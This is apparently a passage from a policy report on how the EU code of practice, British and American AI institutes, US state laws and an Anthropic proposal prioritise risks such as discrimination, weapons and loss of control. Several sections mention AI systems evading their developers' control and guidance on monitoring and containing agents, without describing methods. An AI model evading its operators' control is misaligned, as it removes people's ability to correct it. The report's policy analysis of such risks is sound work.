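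Under the drafters' narrow reading, discrimination could hardly ever qualify as a systemic risk, which makes it odd that Recital 110 gives it as an example. The Commission's power to designate a model for its reach would also lose much of its purpose, since the provider of a widely used but less advanced model might have no systemic risks to assess. CDT also points out that the "serious incidents" providers must report include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider would therefore have to report discrimination that it had not been required to look for beforehand.

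The text therefore best supports a position between the two. Discrimination can be a systemic risk, and a provider must examine whether its model creates one, but the Act doesn't make every rights harm systemic. This reading supports the critics on the main point, which is that the examination isn't optional.

It remains unclear how closely a risk must be linked to advanced capabilities. "Specific to" could mean that only the most advanced models cause a harm, or that their capabilities make it substantially worse. Under the stricter meaning, even mandatory risks might not qualify, because search engines and textbooks already give some help to people who want to build weapons. In December the drafters described the weapons risk as one of "significantly lowering the barriers of entry", which fits the looser meaning. Under that meaning, discrimination would also count if greater capabilities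 made it substantially worse.

There is some evidence that bias can grow with capability. CDT cites research on prejudice against speakers of African-American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. One study of one kind of prejudice can't establish a general trend, but it is enough to show that providers can't assume bias will disappear as models improve.

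A voluntary code can't settle what "systemic risk" means for everyone, as the AI Office pointed out in a note to the December draft. It explained that the term must have the same meaning for all providers, including those who don't sign, and that some of the lists might belong in its own guidelines instead. Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

### The final arrangement

The final text removed the headings "Selected" and "Other", which ALLAI had criticised. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, applies only to providers of the most capable models and not to the makers of products built on them. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, a provider works through these steps:

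1. It compiles a list of risks the model could cause, using five types from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the risks on the list and identifies which of them are systemic.
3. It adds the four specified risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), whatever the analysis found.
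4. For each systemic risk, it develops scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluates the model and estimates the risk.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them before it goes ahead.

How discrimination is treated depends on the analysis in the second step. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the code characterises risks by essential attributes taken from the Act, so a provider can still ask whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as in the March draft. However, the provider must now consider fundamental rights as part of the procedure. Torchio and Goodger add that it must document the process and publish a summary of its findings.

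Commentators have described the result differently. ALLAI welcomed a text that "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls it a compromise and notes that the four specified risks hardly mention fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. ALLAI's description fits the first step, where all five types have equal standing, but not the third, where only the four specified risks are certain to go forward. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision of the code, due by 2027, to list more types of rights risk, including discrimination.

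ALLAI also objects that providers themselves define what level of each systemic risk is acceptable. It argues that no systemic risk should count as acceptable and that a commercial company shouldn't make the decision. The first claim would be hard to apply literally, since almost any capable model carries some risk of helping with a cyberattack. The second is stronger, and it applies twice to discrimination, because the provider decides first whether the risk is systemic and then how much of it to accept.

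### Following a discrimination risk through the procedure

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the provider's analysis. Suppose 500 employers use recruitment products built on the same new model, and each screens 10,000 applicants a year. If a fifth of the five million applicants belong to a minority group, and the model lowers that group's chance of an interview by two percentage points, about 20,000 people a year would lose an interview.

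The provider would find it hard to leave this risk off its initial list, because discrimination is plainly a risk to fundamental rights. The risk also spreads through the value chain, since one fault in the model affects every product built on it. The provider could dispute whether 20,000 lost interviews are a significant impact on a market of about 450 million people, but the number of lost interviews would grow with each new customer.

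The provider is most likely to exclude the risk when it considers the connection to high-impact capabilities. It might test an older, weaker model, find the same two-point gap, and conclude that the bias isn't specific to advanced models. It would then record its reasons and do no further work on discrimination under this part of the code. Another provider with the same results might reason that employers trust only the new model to screen thousands of applicants without supervision, so its capabilities turned a minor fault into a large-scale harm. Both conclusions rest on plausible readings of "specific to".

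If the second provider's argument prevailed, discrimination would go through the remaining steps. The provider would have to choose a measure of fairness, test the model in realistic hiring conditions and decide how large a gap to accept. It might change the model, or restrict the model's use in hiring until it had reduced the gap.

For biological weapons, by contrast, the provider would have to assess the risk and explain why it was acceptable even if the model scored badly on every biology test. The assessment might be short, but the provider couldn't omit it by arguing that older models or textbooks were just as helpful. The provider could use that argument only to lower its estimate of the risk.

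A provider that decided discrimination was not a systemic risk could still have to report it after release. ALLAI explains that signatories must report serious harm, including violations of fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But discrimination is harder to notice than a power failure because it may show up only across many decisions, and a provider that has already ruled it out as a systemic risk has little reason to look for it.

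### Who signed, and what they assess

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. ALLAI lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, saying the code could harm AI innovation in Europe. Meta is still subject to Article 55 but has to show compliance in other ways.

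Many large providers might not have signed a code that required them to assess discrimination. The campaign groups thought the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code for this reason. If they were right, the drafters covered fewer harms so that more companies would sign. Nobody can test that explanation directly, because companies never had to decide whether to sign the December version.

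There is little evidence on whether signatories assess more than the four specified risks. The campaign groups' review found little about rights in company frameworks, but it predates the final code, so it can't show how providers responded to the new procedure. ALLAI considers the code largely a formal version of existing company practice, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies that organised their safety work around weapons and cyberattacks would have to build something new to assess discrimination in the same way, unless they conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

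Outsiders can't easily check such a conclusion. Providers send their full reports on each model to the AI Office, but may publish only redacted versions or short summaries. External evaluators might notice an omission, but CDT found that the March draft required them to assess only the risks a provider had already identified. The final code also lets a provider skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one on the market or if it can't find a suitable evaluator.

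Early cooperation between the Commission and signatories has also dealt with the specified risks. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports on the third meeting of the Commission's Signatory Taskforce. The meeting covered how companies should forecast when models will become more capable and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the specified risk closest to fundamental rights, so this work has some value for people concerned about elections and free choice, but little for someone whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly.

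The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The office can request information and open investigations, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If it asked several providers for their initial lists and their reasons for excluding discrimination, it could see whether they apply the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the same way. It would need enough staff to question those reasons. Torchio and Goodger urged the office to recruit more technical experts and compared it with Britain's AISI, which had about 250 employees.

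## What happened to the concerns that Britain and the United States put second?

In 2025, while European drafters argued over discrimination, the British and American governments narrowed the work of their AI safety institutes. Each removed "safety" from its institute's name and centred the remit on security. Some of the dropped concerns reached another office, a regulator or a legislature within months, though often in a changed form.

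### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

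Kyle presented the new name as a clearer label for existing work. In a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the team's work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias. A spokesperson for his department went further, telling UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

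The institute's history only partly supports them. When the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set it up in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that promise and says the remit still covered wider effects on society when Kyle spoke. Bias was part of the institute's job, even if few of its staff worked on it. Kyle's wording is consistent with that history, but the spokesperson's is harder to reconcile with Sunak's promise.

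If Kyle was right that the work wouldn't change, the institute had few bias projects to stop, and the government mainly gave up the option of testing for bias later. The institute tests some models before their release, and it could have added bias tests as better methods appeared. Keeping that option would also have let critics hold ministers to Sunak's promise.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told the newspaper that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected to treating security and transparency as rivals because he believed public confidence needs both. The AI Now Institute,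 an American research group, was more worried about what was being added to the scope. It argued that using the most advanced models in defence creates its own security risks, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models.

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. This is a fair argument about timing, because an institute that tests new models is well placed to follow fast-moving capabilities. However, he did not compare that trend with how quickly bias was changing.

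The new remit covers biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, all of which involve a person who intends harm. It isn't limited to catastrophes, since fraud and child abuse images already affect many people but a single case of either is not a catastrophe. A biased hiring tool usually involves no one who intends harm, so it falls outside a security remit however many applicants it affects.

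### Where Britain sent bias

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. The spokesperson also mentioned support for regulators. None of these was a new body set up to take over from AISI.

The government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, in 2023, more than a year before the renaming. The competition funded projects that tried to reduce discrimination in particular uses of AI. Such grants can produce useful methods, but they don't require developers or employers to adopt them.

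AI assurance means checking that a system does what its supplier claims, for instance through an audit. In September 2025 the department published a roadmap for building a market of independent assurance firms, including plans for professional standards and a fund for new techniques. An auditor from that market could check a hiring tool for bias, but only if a customer requested it or a law required it. The roadmap covers who will do the checking and how well, but largely leaves paying customers to choose which harms to check for.

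The regulators have done the most concrete work. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, reported on its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. In June 2025 the ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than a grant or a voluntary audit.

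The ICO does address bias in hiring, and did so before AISI dropped the subject. But its powers come from data protection law and apply most naturally once an organisation is processing people's information. It has no arrangement like AISI's for testing the most capable models before release. If a new model has a fault that will later affect hundreds of recruitment products, the ICO will probably discover it one product at a time.

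### A new remit for the American institute

In the United States, the change began in the president's first week in office. After revoking Executive Order 14110, Donald Trump signed an order calling for an AI action plan and an immediate review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. One result of the earlier policy was the US AI Safety Institute, which had written the draft misuse guideline AI 800-1.

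The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies.

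That list omits bias, privacy and interpretability. It also omits loss of control, which Executive Order 14110 had included among its examples of serious danger. The word "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to add later, because in mid-2025 evaluators found it much easier to show that a model answered questions about viruses than to show that one might escape its operators.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports. CAISI was soon renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The remit NIST now publishes for the centre is almost word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" substituted, so this second renaming did not change the priority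 of any risk.

### Being put first did not bring much authority

Work on the risks that CAISI was told to address advanced less than its remit suggests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed tests in classified settings.

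But no developer or federal official has to act on the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 analysis, describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before it went offline, but the decision to impose the controls came out of a contest among the president's advisers. In their published accounts of new models that year, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

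Money explains part of the difference. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan that the centre will spend over two years. On either figure, the United States, where most of the leading models are built, spends far less than Britain on testing them.

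The centre has also had trouble keeping a director and publishing its work. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order was probably the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by praising the removal of constraints on developers. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers.

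The pause seems to have affected reports on particular models more than work on methods. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for public comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Standards committees can use a published method even if they never see the results, but buyers and researchers need the results to know whether a given model is dangerous.

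Some observers think moving the centre closer to the president might bring it more influence and funding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter also puts decisions behind executive secrecy and draws attention away from risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Both views can be right, because a White House that takes more interest in cyberattacks may fund more tests for them and still leave nobody in the centre responsible for discrimination.

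### How bias came back as a question of neutrality

The federal government remained concerned about some kinds of bias. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI Risk Management Framework.

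That request covered less of the framework than it may seem to. The framework mentions DEI mainly in its advice on who should take part in managing risk, and the plan didn't ask NIST to delete the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed". Even so, a company reading both documents could reasonably conclude that the government had become less interested in that characteristic.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool and that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. One of the order's examples was an image generator that had changed the race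 or sex of historical figures. Mike Solana had complained about this kind of case when he objected to wide definitions of AI safety.

The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing guidance in December 2025. Agencies were to write the principles into contracts for language models and ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Users were to have a way to report answers that broke the principles. A supplier that broke the terms and failed to fix the problem could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

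These rules cover what a model writes, while discrimination law covers how an organisation treats people. An agency could buy a chatbot that gives balanced answers about abortion but ranks women's job applications below men's. The reverse is also possible. A separate memo of April 2025 partly fills the gap inside government, though it doesn't bind private employers. It requires agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before using them for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, and to offer a way to appeal.

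Federal policy for private employers moved the other way. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. The four-fifths guideline on hiring is a test for disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, but a federal agency is now less likely to help them.

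Political neutrality is no easier to measure than other kinds of bias in chatbots. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in the comparison. An evaluator can count these repetitions reliably, but someone has to choose which narratives to include. A test of neutrality on American politics would need a similar list, and the two main parties would be unlikely to agree on one. The purchasing guidance mostly avoids this problem by relying on documents and a complaints channel instead of a score.

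The American government dropped one kind of bias from its priorities and made avoiding another a contract requirement. About five months passed between the order and the guidance. The government treated the two differently mainly because the president wanted one of them addressed, and which was easier to measure or did more damage had little to do with it.

### What the states cover

American states have dealt with the two sets of harms in separate laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 address catastrophic risk, while Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed discrimination. The table covers the three laws whose definitions are most useful to compare.

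| Law | Harm it addresses | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons help, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As passed by legislators, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or a model's autonomous crimes; later amendments moved it closer to California's law | Signed December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 |
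| Colorado, SB 24-205 | "Algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait | Signed May 2024; original start of 1 February 2026, postponed to 30 June 2026 |

The definitions leave a wide gap between them. Suppose a fault in one model denies 20,000 people a job interview, as in the earlier example about the European code. California's law would not treat that as catastrophic, because no single incident caused it and nobody was killed or injured. Colorado's law could cover it, but only for people in Colorado, and only if the difference in treatment was unlawful. A chatbot that helped a criminal poison ten people would fall outside both laws, although ordinary criminal law would apply to the poisoner.

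The laws also place duties on different companies. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state, and explain how they take account of national and international standards. Colorado's law was written for developers of systems that make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and for the organisations that use those systems, most of which will never train a model.

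Both laws give standards some legal effect. A California developer that ignores a recognised standard on misuse has to publish a framework that shows the omission. Colorado offered a stronger incentive: a company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's broad 2023 framework would therefore have mattered more in a Colorado court than to the federal government. If NIST rewrites it, as the AI Action Plan recommended, that could also change the standard that a state discrimination law applies to companies.

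Colorado has had far more trouble than California putting its law into effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025 after they failed to agree on how to narrow it, so applicants could not rely on it until more than two years after the governor signed it, at the earliest. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed. The number of companies involved is probably part of the reason. A handful of developers had to comply with SB 53, and several already published similar frameworks. Colorado's law would have affected banks, hospitals, landlords and employers across the state, each with reasons to object.

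In December 2025 Trump added to the pressure by signing an order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's. The order argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results so that outcomes would not differ between groups.

The complaint has some basis, because software can't always select two groups at equal rates and still follow its best estimates. But it's a stronger objection to a badly chosen fairness standard than to Colorado's law. The law's definition covers unlawful treatment or impact without naming a statistical measure, so it doesn't require equal selection rates.

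### Anthropic's proposal for a federal law

The dispute over state laws raised the question of which state rules Congress would override if it passed a federal AI law. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have raised CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million and put it in charge of licensing outside auditors. Transformer reports that the bill's clause on overriding state law was too broad for most Democrats, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

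In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic proposed a federal law limited to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the proposal could cover a developer that SB 53 does not.

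Anthropic would require these developers to:

- test their models for the four risks and publish summaries of the results;
- publish an overall risk report at least every six months;
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days;
- give a qualified outside evaluator access to the models and the unredacted reports.

Anthropic chose these four because it thinks the harm would be severe, hard to reverse, and plausibly made possible by advanced models soon. Discrimination fits these conditions less well, just as it was a weaker fit for the European drafters' test. In its 2024 essay on outside testing, the company named discrimination among the issues that need oversight, but by 2026 it was leaving that oversight to others.

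Under the proposal, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the functions it has chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. A law such as Colorado's would survive, as would ordinary lawsuits, and complying with the federal rules would give a company no immunity from those lawsuits. Congress could still override California's and New York's requirements for testing and reporting on catastrophic risk.

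Anthropic would benefit from one set of rules for its most expensive duties, and it already does most of what the proposal demands. But a company concerned only with its own costs would have asked for a broad override of state law and protection from lawsuits, so Anthropic's position on state law is more credible than its choice of risks alone would be. The proposal's weakness is how much the states can do with the authority they keep. A federal law would create an agency with auditors, reports and penalties for four risks, while action on discrimination would depend on each state legislature's willingness to do what Colorado found so difficult.

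### When loss of control returned

Loss of control was arguably more urgent than most of the concerns that CAISI's remit left out, and Britain never dropped it. In the statement that renamed the institute, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He called AISI critical to dealing with those risks. The new name suggested a focus on attackers, but the institute could continue its work on loss of control.

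In the United States the subject came back in stages. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability and ways to control AI systems, led by the defence research agency DARPA with help from CAISI. It also recommended that NIST include AI incidents in the government's existing practice for responding to cyber incidents. California then included AI systems evading their developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, so companies were legally required to consider it from January 2026.

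After incidents with AI agents in 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on 16 October for managing such incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST described the guidance as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation.

The guidance came almost 15 months after that recommendation, about 16 months after CAISI received a remit that didn't mention the subject, and nearly three years after Executive Order 14110. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, so staff were working on the problem before the guidance came out that October. That preparation probably shortened the final stage, and it is the best argument for keeping a few people working on a risk that a remit doesn't put first.

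The delay also shows a weakness in working only on "demonstrable" risks, because by the time anyone can demonstrate loss of control outside a test, some of the harm has already happened.

### Which concerns found another home

In the table, US delays run from CAISI's remit of June 2025, and British delays run from AISI's renaming in February 2025.

| Concern | Where it went | Delay | What that home leaves out |
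|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring and similar decisions, Britain | The data protection regulator | None, since audits had begun earlier | Tests of general-purpose models before release |
| Political slant, United States | Federal purchasing rules | 6 months | Discrimination against people |
| Discrimination, United States | Colorado's law and older civil-rights law | At least 12 months for Colorado's law | Most other states; much federal enforcement |
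| Loss of control, United States | California's law, then federal guidance | 7 months, then 16 months | A binding federal duty |
| Interpretability, United States | A recommended research programme | Under 2 months | Any requirement on developers |

Loss of control is now the most firmly established of these concerns. A state law, federal guidance and Anthropic's proposal now cover it, and one of the NIST consortium's task groups is working on monitoring and containing agents. It also resembles the risks that governments had already put first, so the same evaluators, companies and agencies could take it on.

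Transparency advanced in a different way, through duties that serve other concerns. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and federal buyers ask for documents about a model's neutrality. A rejected job applicant learns nothing about her own case from a company's biosecurity framework. In 2021, NIST had in mind transparency that gives the person affected an explanation, and these laws have added very little of that kind.

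Both countries mostly left privacy to existing laws and regulators. Britain has a general data protection law and a regulator. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and neither CAISI's remit nor the catastrophic-risk laws fill that gap, so protection still varies by state and industry.

Bias in general-purpose models is the clearest case of a concern that no public body is responsible for. British regulators can examine a recruitment product, and American applicants can sue an employer, but neither country has a public body whose job is to test a leading model for discrimination before thousands of businesses build on it. Until February 2025, AISI had a mandate that could have covered this. The European code leaves the question to each provider's own analysis. The evidence on bias benchmarks gives one reason for caution, since a poor test can mislead, but it doesn't explain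 the gap, because tests of biological uplift are also imprecise and governments assigned staff to improve them.

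## Which order produces usable standards sooner, and can both run at once?

It is unclear whether a short list of risks produces a usable standard sooner, as people who want to start with misuse often expect. In Europe, drafters finished the code of practice, which specifies four risks, about eight months after their first draft. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI missed two deadlines, and legislators postponed the duties that depend on them. These dates seem to support starting with a short list, but the two projects differed in much more than their lists of risks. An American guideline limited to misuse seems never to have got past the draft stage.

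### Six projects compared

The table dates each project from the event that prompted it, such as a workshop, an executive order or a request from the European Commission. For the code, that event is the AI Act's entry into force. SP 1270 is NIST's guidance on bias, and EN 18286 is the European standard on quality management.

| Project | Start | Public drafts | Deadline | Result | Months from start | Months from first draft |
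|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 1270 (bias) | August 2020 | June 2021 | None | Final, March 2022 | 19 | 9 |
| NIST AI 600-1 (generative AI, twelve risks) | October 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 | Final, July 2024 | 9 | 3 |
| NIST AI 800-1 (misuse) | October 2023 | July 2024, January 2025 | July 2024 | No final version | – | – |
| Code of practice | August 2024 | November and December 2024, March 2025 | May 2025 | Final, July 2025 | 11 | 8 |
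| EN 18286 | May 2023 | Autumn 2025 | April 2025, then August 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 | 38 | About 8 |
| Other harmonised standards, including data quality, bias and transparency | May 2023 | Vary | April 2025, then August 2025 | In development, October 2026 | Over 41 | – |

The code and EN 18286 both took about eight months to go from first public draft to approved text. Nearly all the difference in their timelines came before that first draft. The code's drafters published a draft within four months of the Act's entry into force, while the European committee JTC 21 took almost two and a half years to put EN 18286 out for public comment.

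JTC 21 wasn't responsible for all of that time. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so the committee spent its first 14 months writing standards for a law that could change. EN 18286 took 23 months from the Act's entry into force, about twice as long as the code.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives April 2025 as the first deadline for the harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC had already reported "significant delays" in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the 2023 request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The committee's own slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give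 the new deadline as August 2026. Whichever date the Commission intended, August 2025 was unrealistic, since the slides expect the first mature drafts at the end of that year.

The slides attribute the delay to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus, and the many new members who had never drafted a standard. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. Wide interest in AI therefore brought in more people, but the committee had to train many of them and find wording everyone could accept.

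In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members supported a draft at the public enquiry, the two bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A year later EN 18286 was still the only finished standard in the series. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that complying with it creates a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management.

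Legislators responded by postponing the duties. The Commission had proposed starting them six or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament rejected that link and chose fixed dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Fixed dates let job applicants know when their protection begins, but companies may have to comply before a standard is finished.

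For some products the delay will last much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could buy a hiring tool launched in November 2027 and use it for years without those rules applying, although discrimination law would still apply.

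The European Union's amending regulation also allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A developer can therefore more easily test its hiring tool for bias before 2027, though the high-risk rules don't yet require it to.

### Did a short list make the code faster?

The European projects differed in at least five ways that could affect their speed.

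| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text | Experts whom the Commission chose, after consultation | A committee from more than 20 countries, by consensus, normally followed by a vote |
| Legal effect | Voluntary, but can help show compliance | Presumption of conformity |
| What it applies to | General-purpose models, with the safety chapter limited to the most capable | Systems for hiring, credit, policing, medicine and many other uses |
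| Detail | Mostly principles and procedures | Test methods and verifiable criteria, where applicable |
| Risks | Four specified, others after analysis | Health, safety and fundamental rights |

A short list could have saved time, because the drafters could borrow from company safety frameworks on weapons and cyberattacks but had less to borrow on discrimination. But the dates within the project don't suggest that discrimination was holding it up. The drafters published both versions that made addressing discrimination mandatory within five months of the Act's entry into force. After they made it optional in March 2025, they took another four months to finish and missed their May deadline. This is only modest evidence, because the last stage of a negotiation tends to be the slowest and the dispute over discrimination may itself have caused delay.

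The way the drafters worked probably mattered more. The chairs could choose between conflicting comments and publish the result, as they did when they overruled objections to the change on discrimination. A consensus committee would have had to keep negotiating. The drafters also needed neither the enquiry nor the formal vote that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists among the normal steps for a European standard. The chairs' authority also let them shorten the list of risks, so the code may have been both fast and narrow because a few people could decide.

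Legal effect also slows a project. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so companies and campaign groups have a reason to contest its wording. The code is weaker but still has some legal benefits. The law firm Paul Weiss (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office promised to treat signatories who followed the code as complying with the relevant duties, and not to enforce the rules in the short term against signatories who still had work to do.

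The range of products adds to the committee's work. The Commission's decision requires the AI standards to be consistent with existing ones for regulated products, so a general rule on accuracy must make sense for both medical devices and lifts. The code's safety chapter, by contrast, applies to a few developers who build broadly similar models.

The code also left more for others to work out. Paul Weiss found that the final version had lost much of the detail on how companies should assess systemic risk and relied more on general principles. Companies could sign the code in 2025, but the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, did not publish its report on how to interpret one of the commitments until October 2026, more than 15 months after the final version. That report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, analyses who inside a company should oversee, own,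 monitor and check each risk, and includes a checklist. The Commission asked JTC 21 to put test methods and verifiable criteria into the standards themselves, which takes longer but should leave less to explain afterwards.

EN 18286 is another reason to doubt that narrow standards are finished sooner because they are narrow. It isn't limited to one harm, yet JTC 21 finished it before the standards on data and bias, probably because quality management had precedents in other industries. A committee that needs a standard quickly may do better to choose a subject with good precedents than one that covers few risks.

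### The misuse guideline that stayed a draft

Two NIST guidelines allow a fairer comparison, because the agency began both under the same executive order with the same deadline. On 26 July 2024, NIST published the final version of the broader guideline, AI 600-1, which covers twelve risks, but only a first draft of the narrower one, AI 800-1, which covers misuse (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024).

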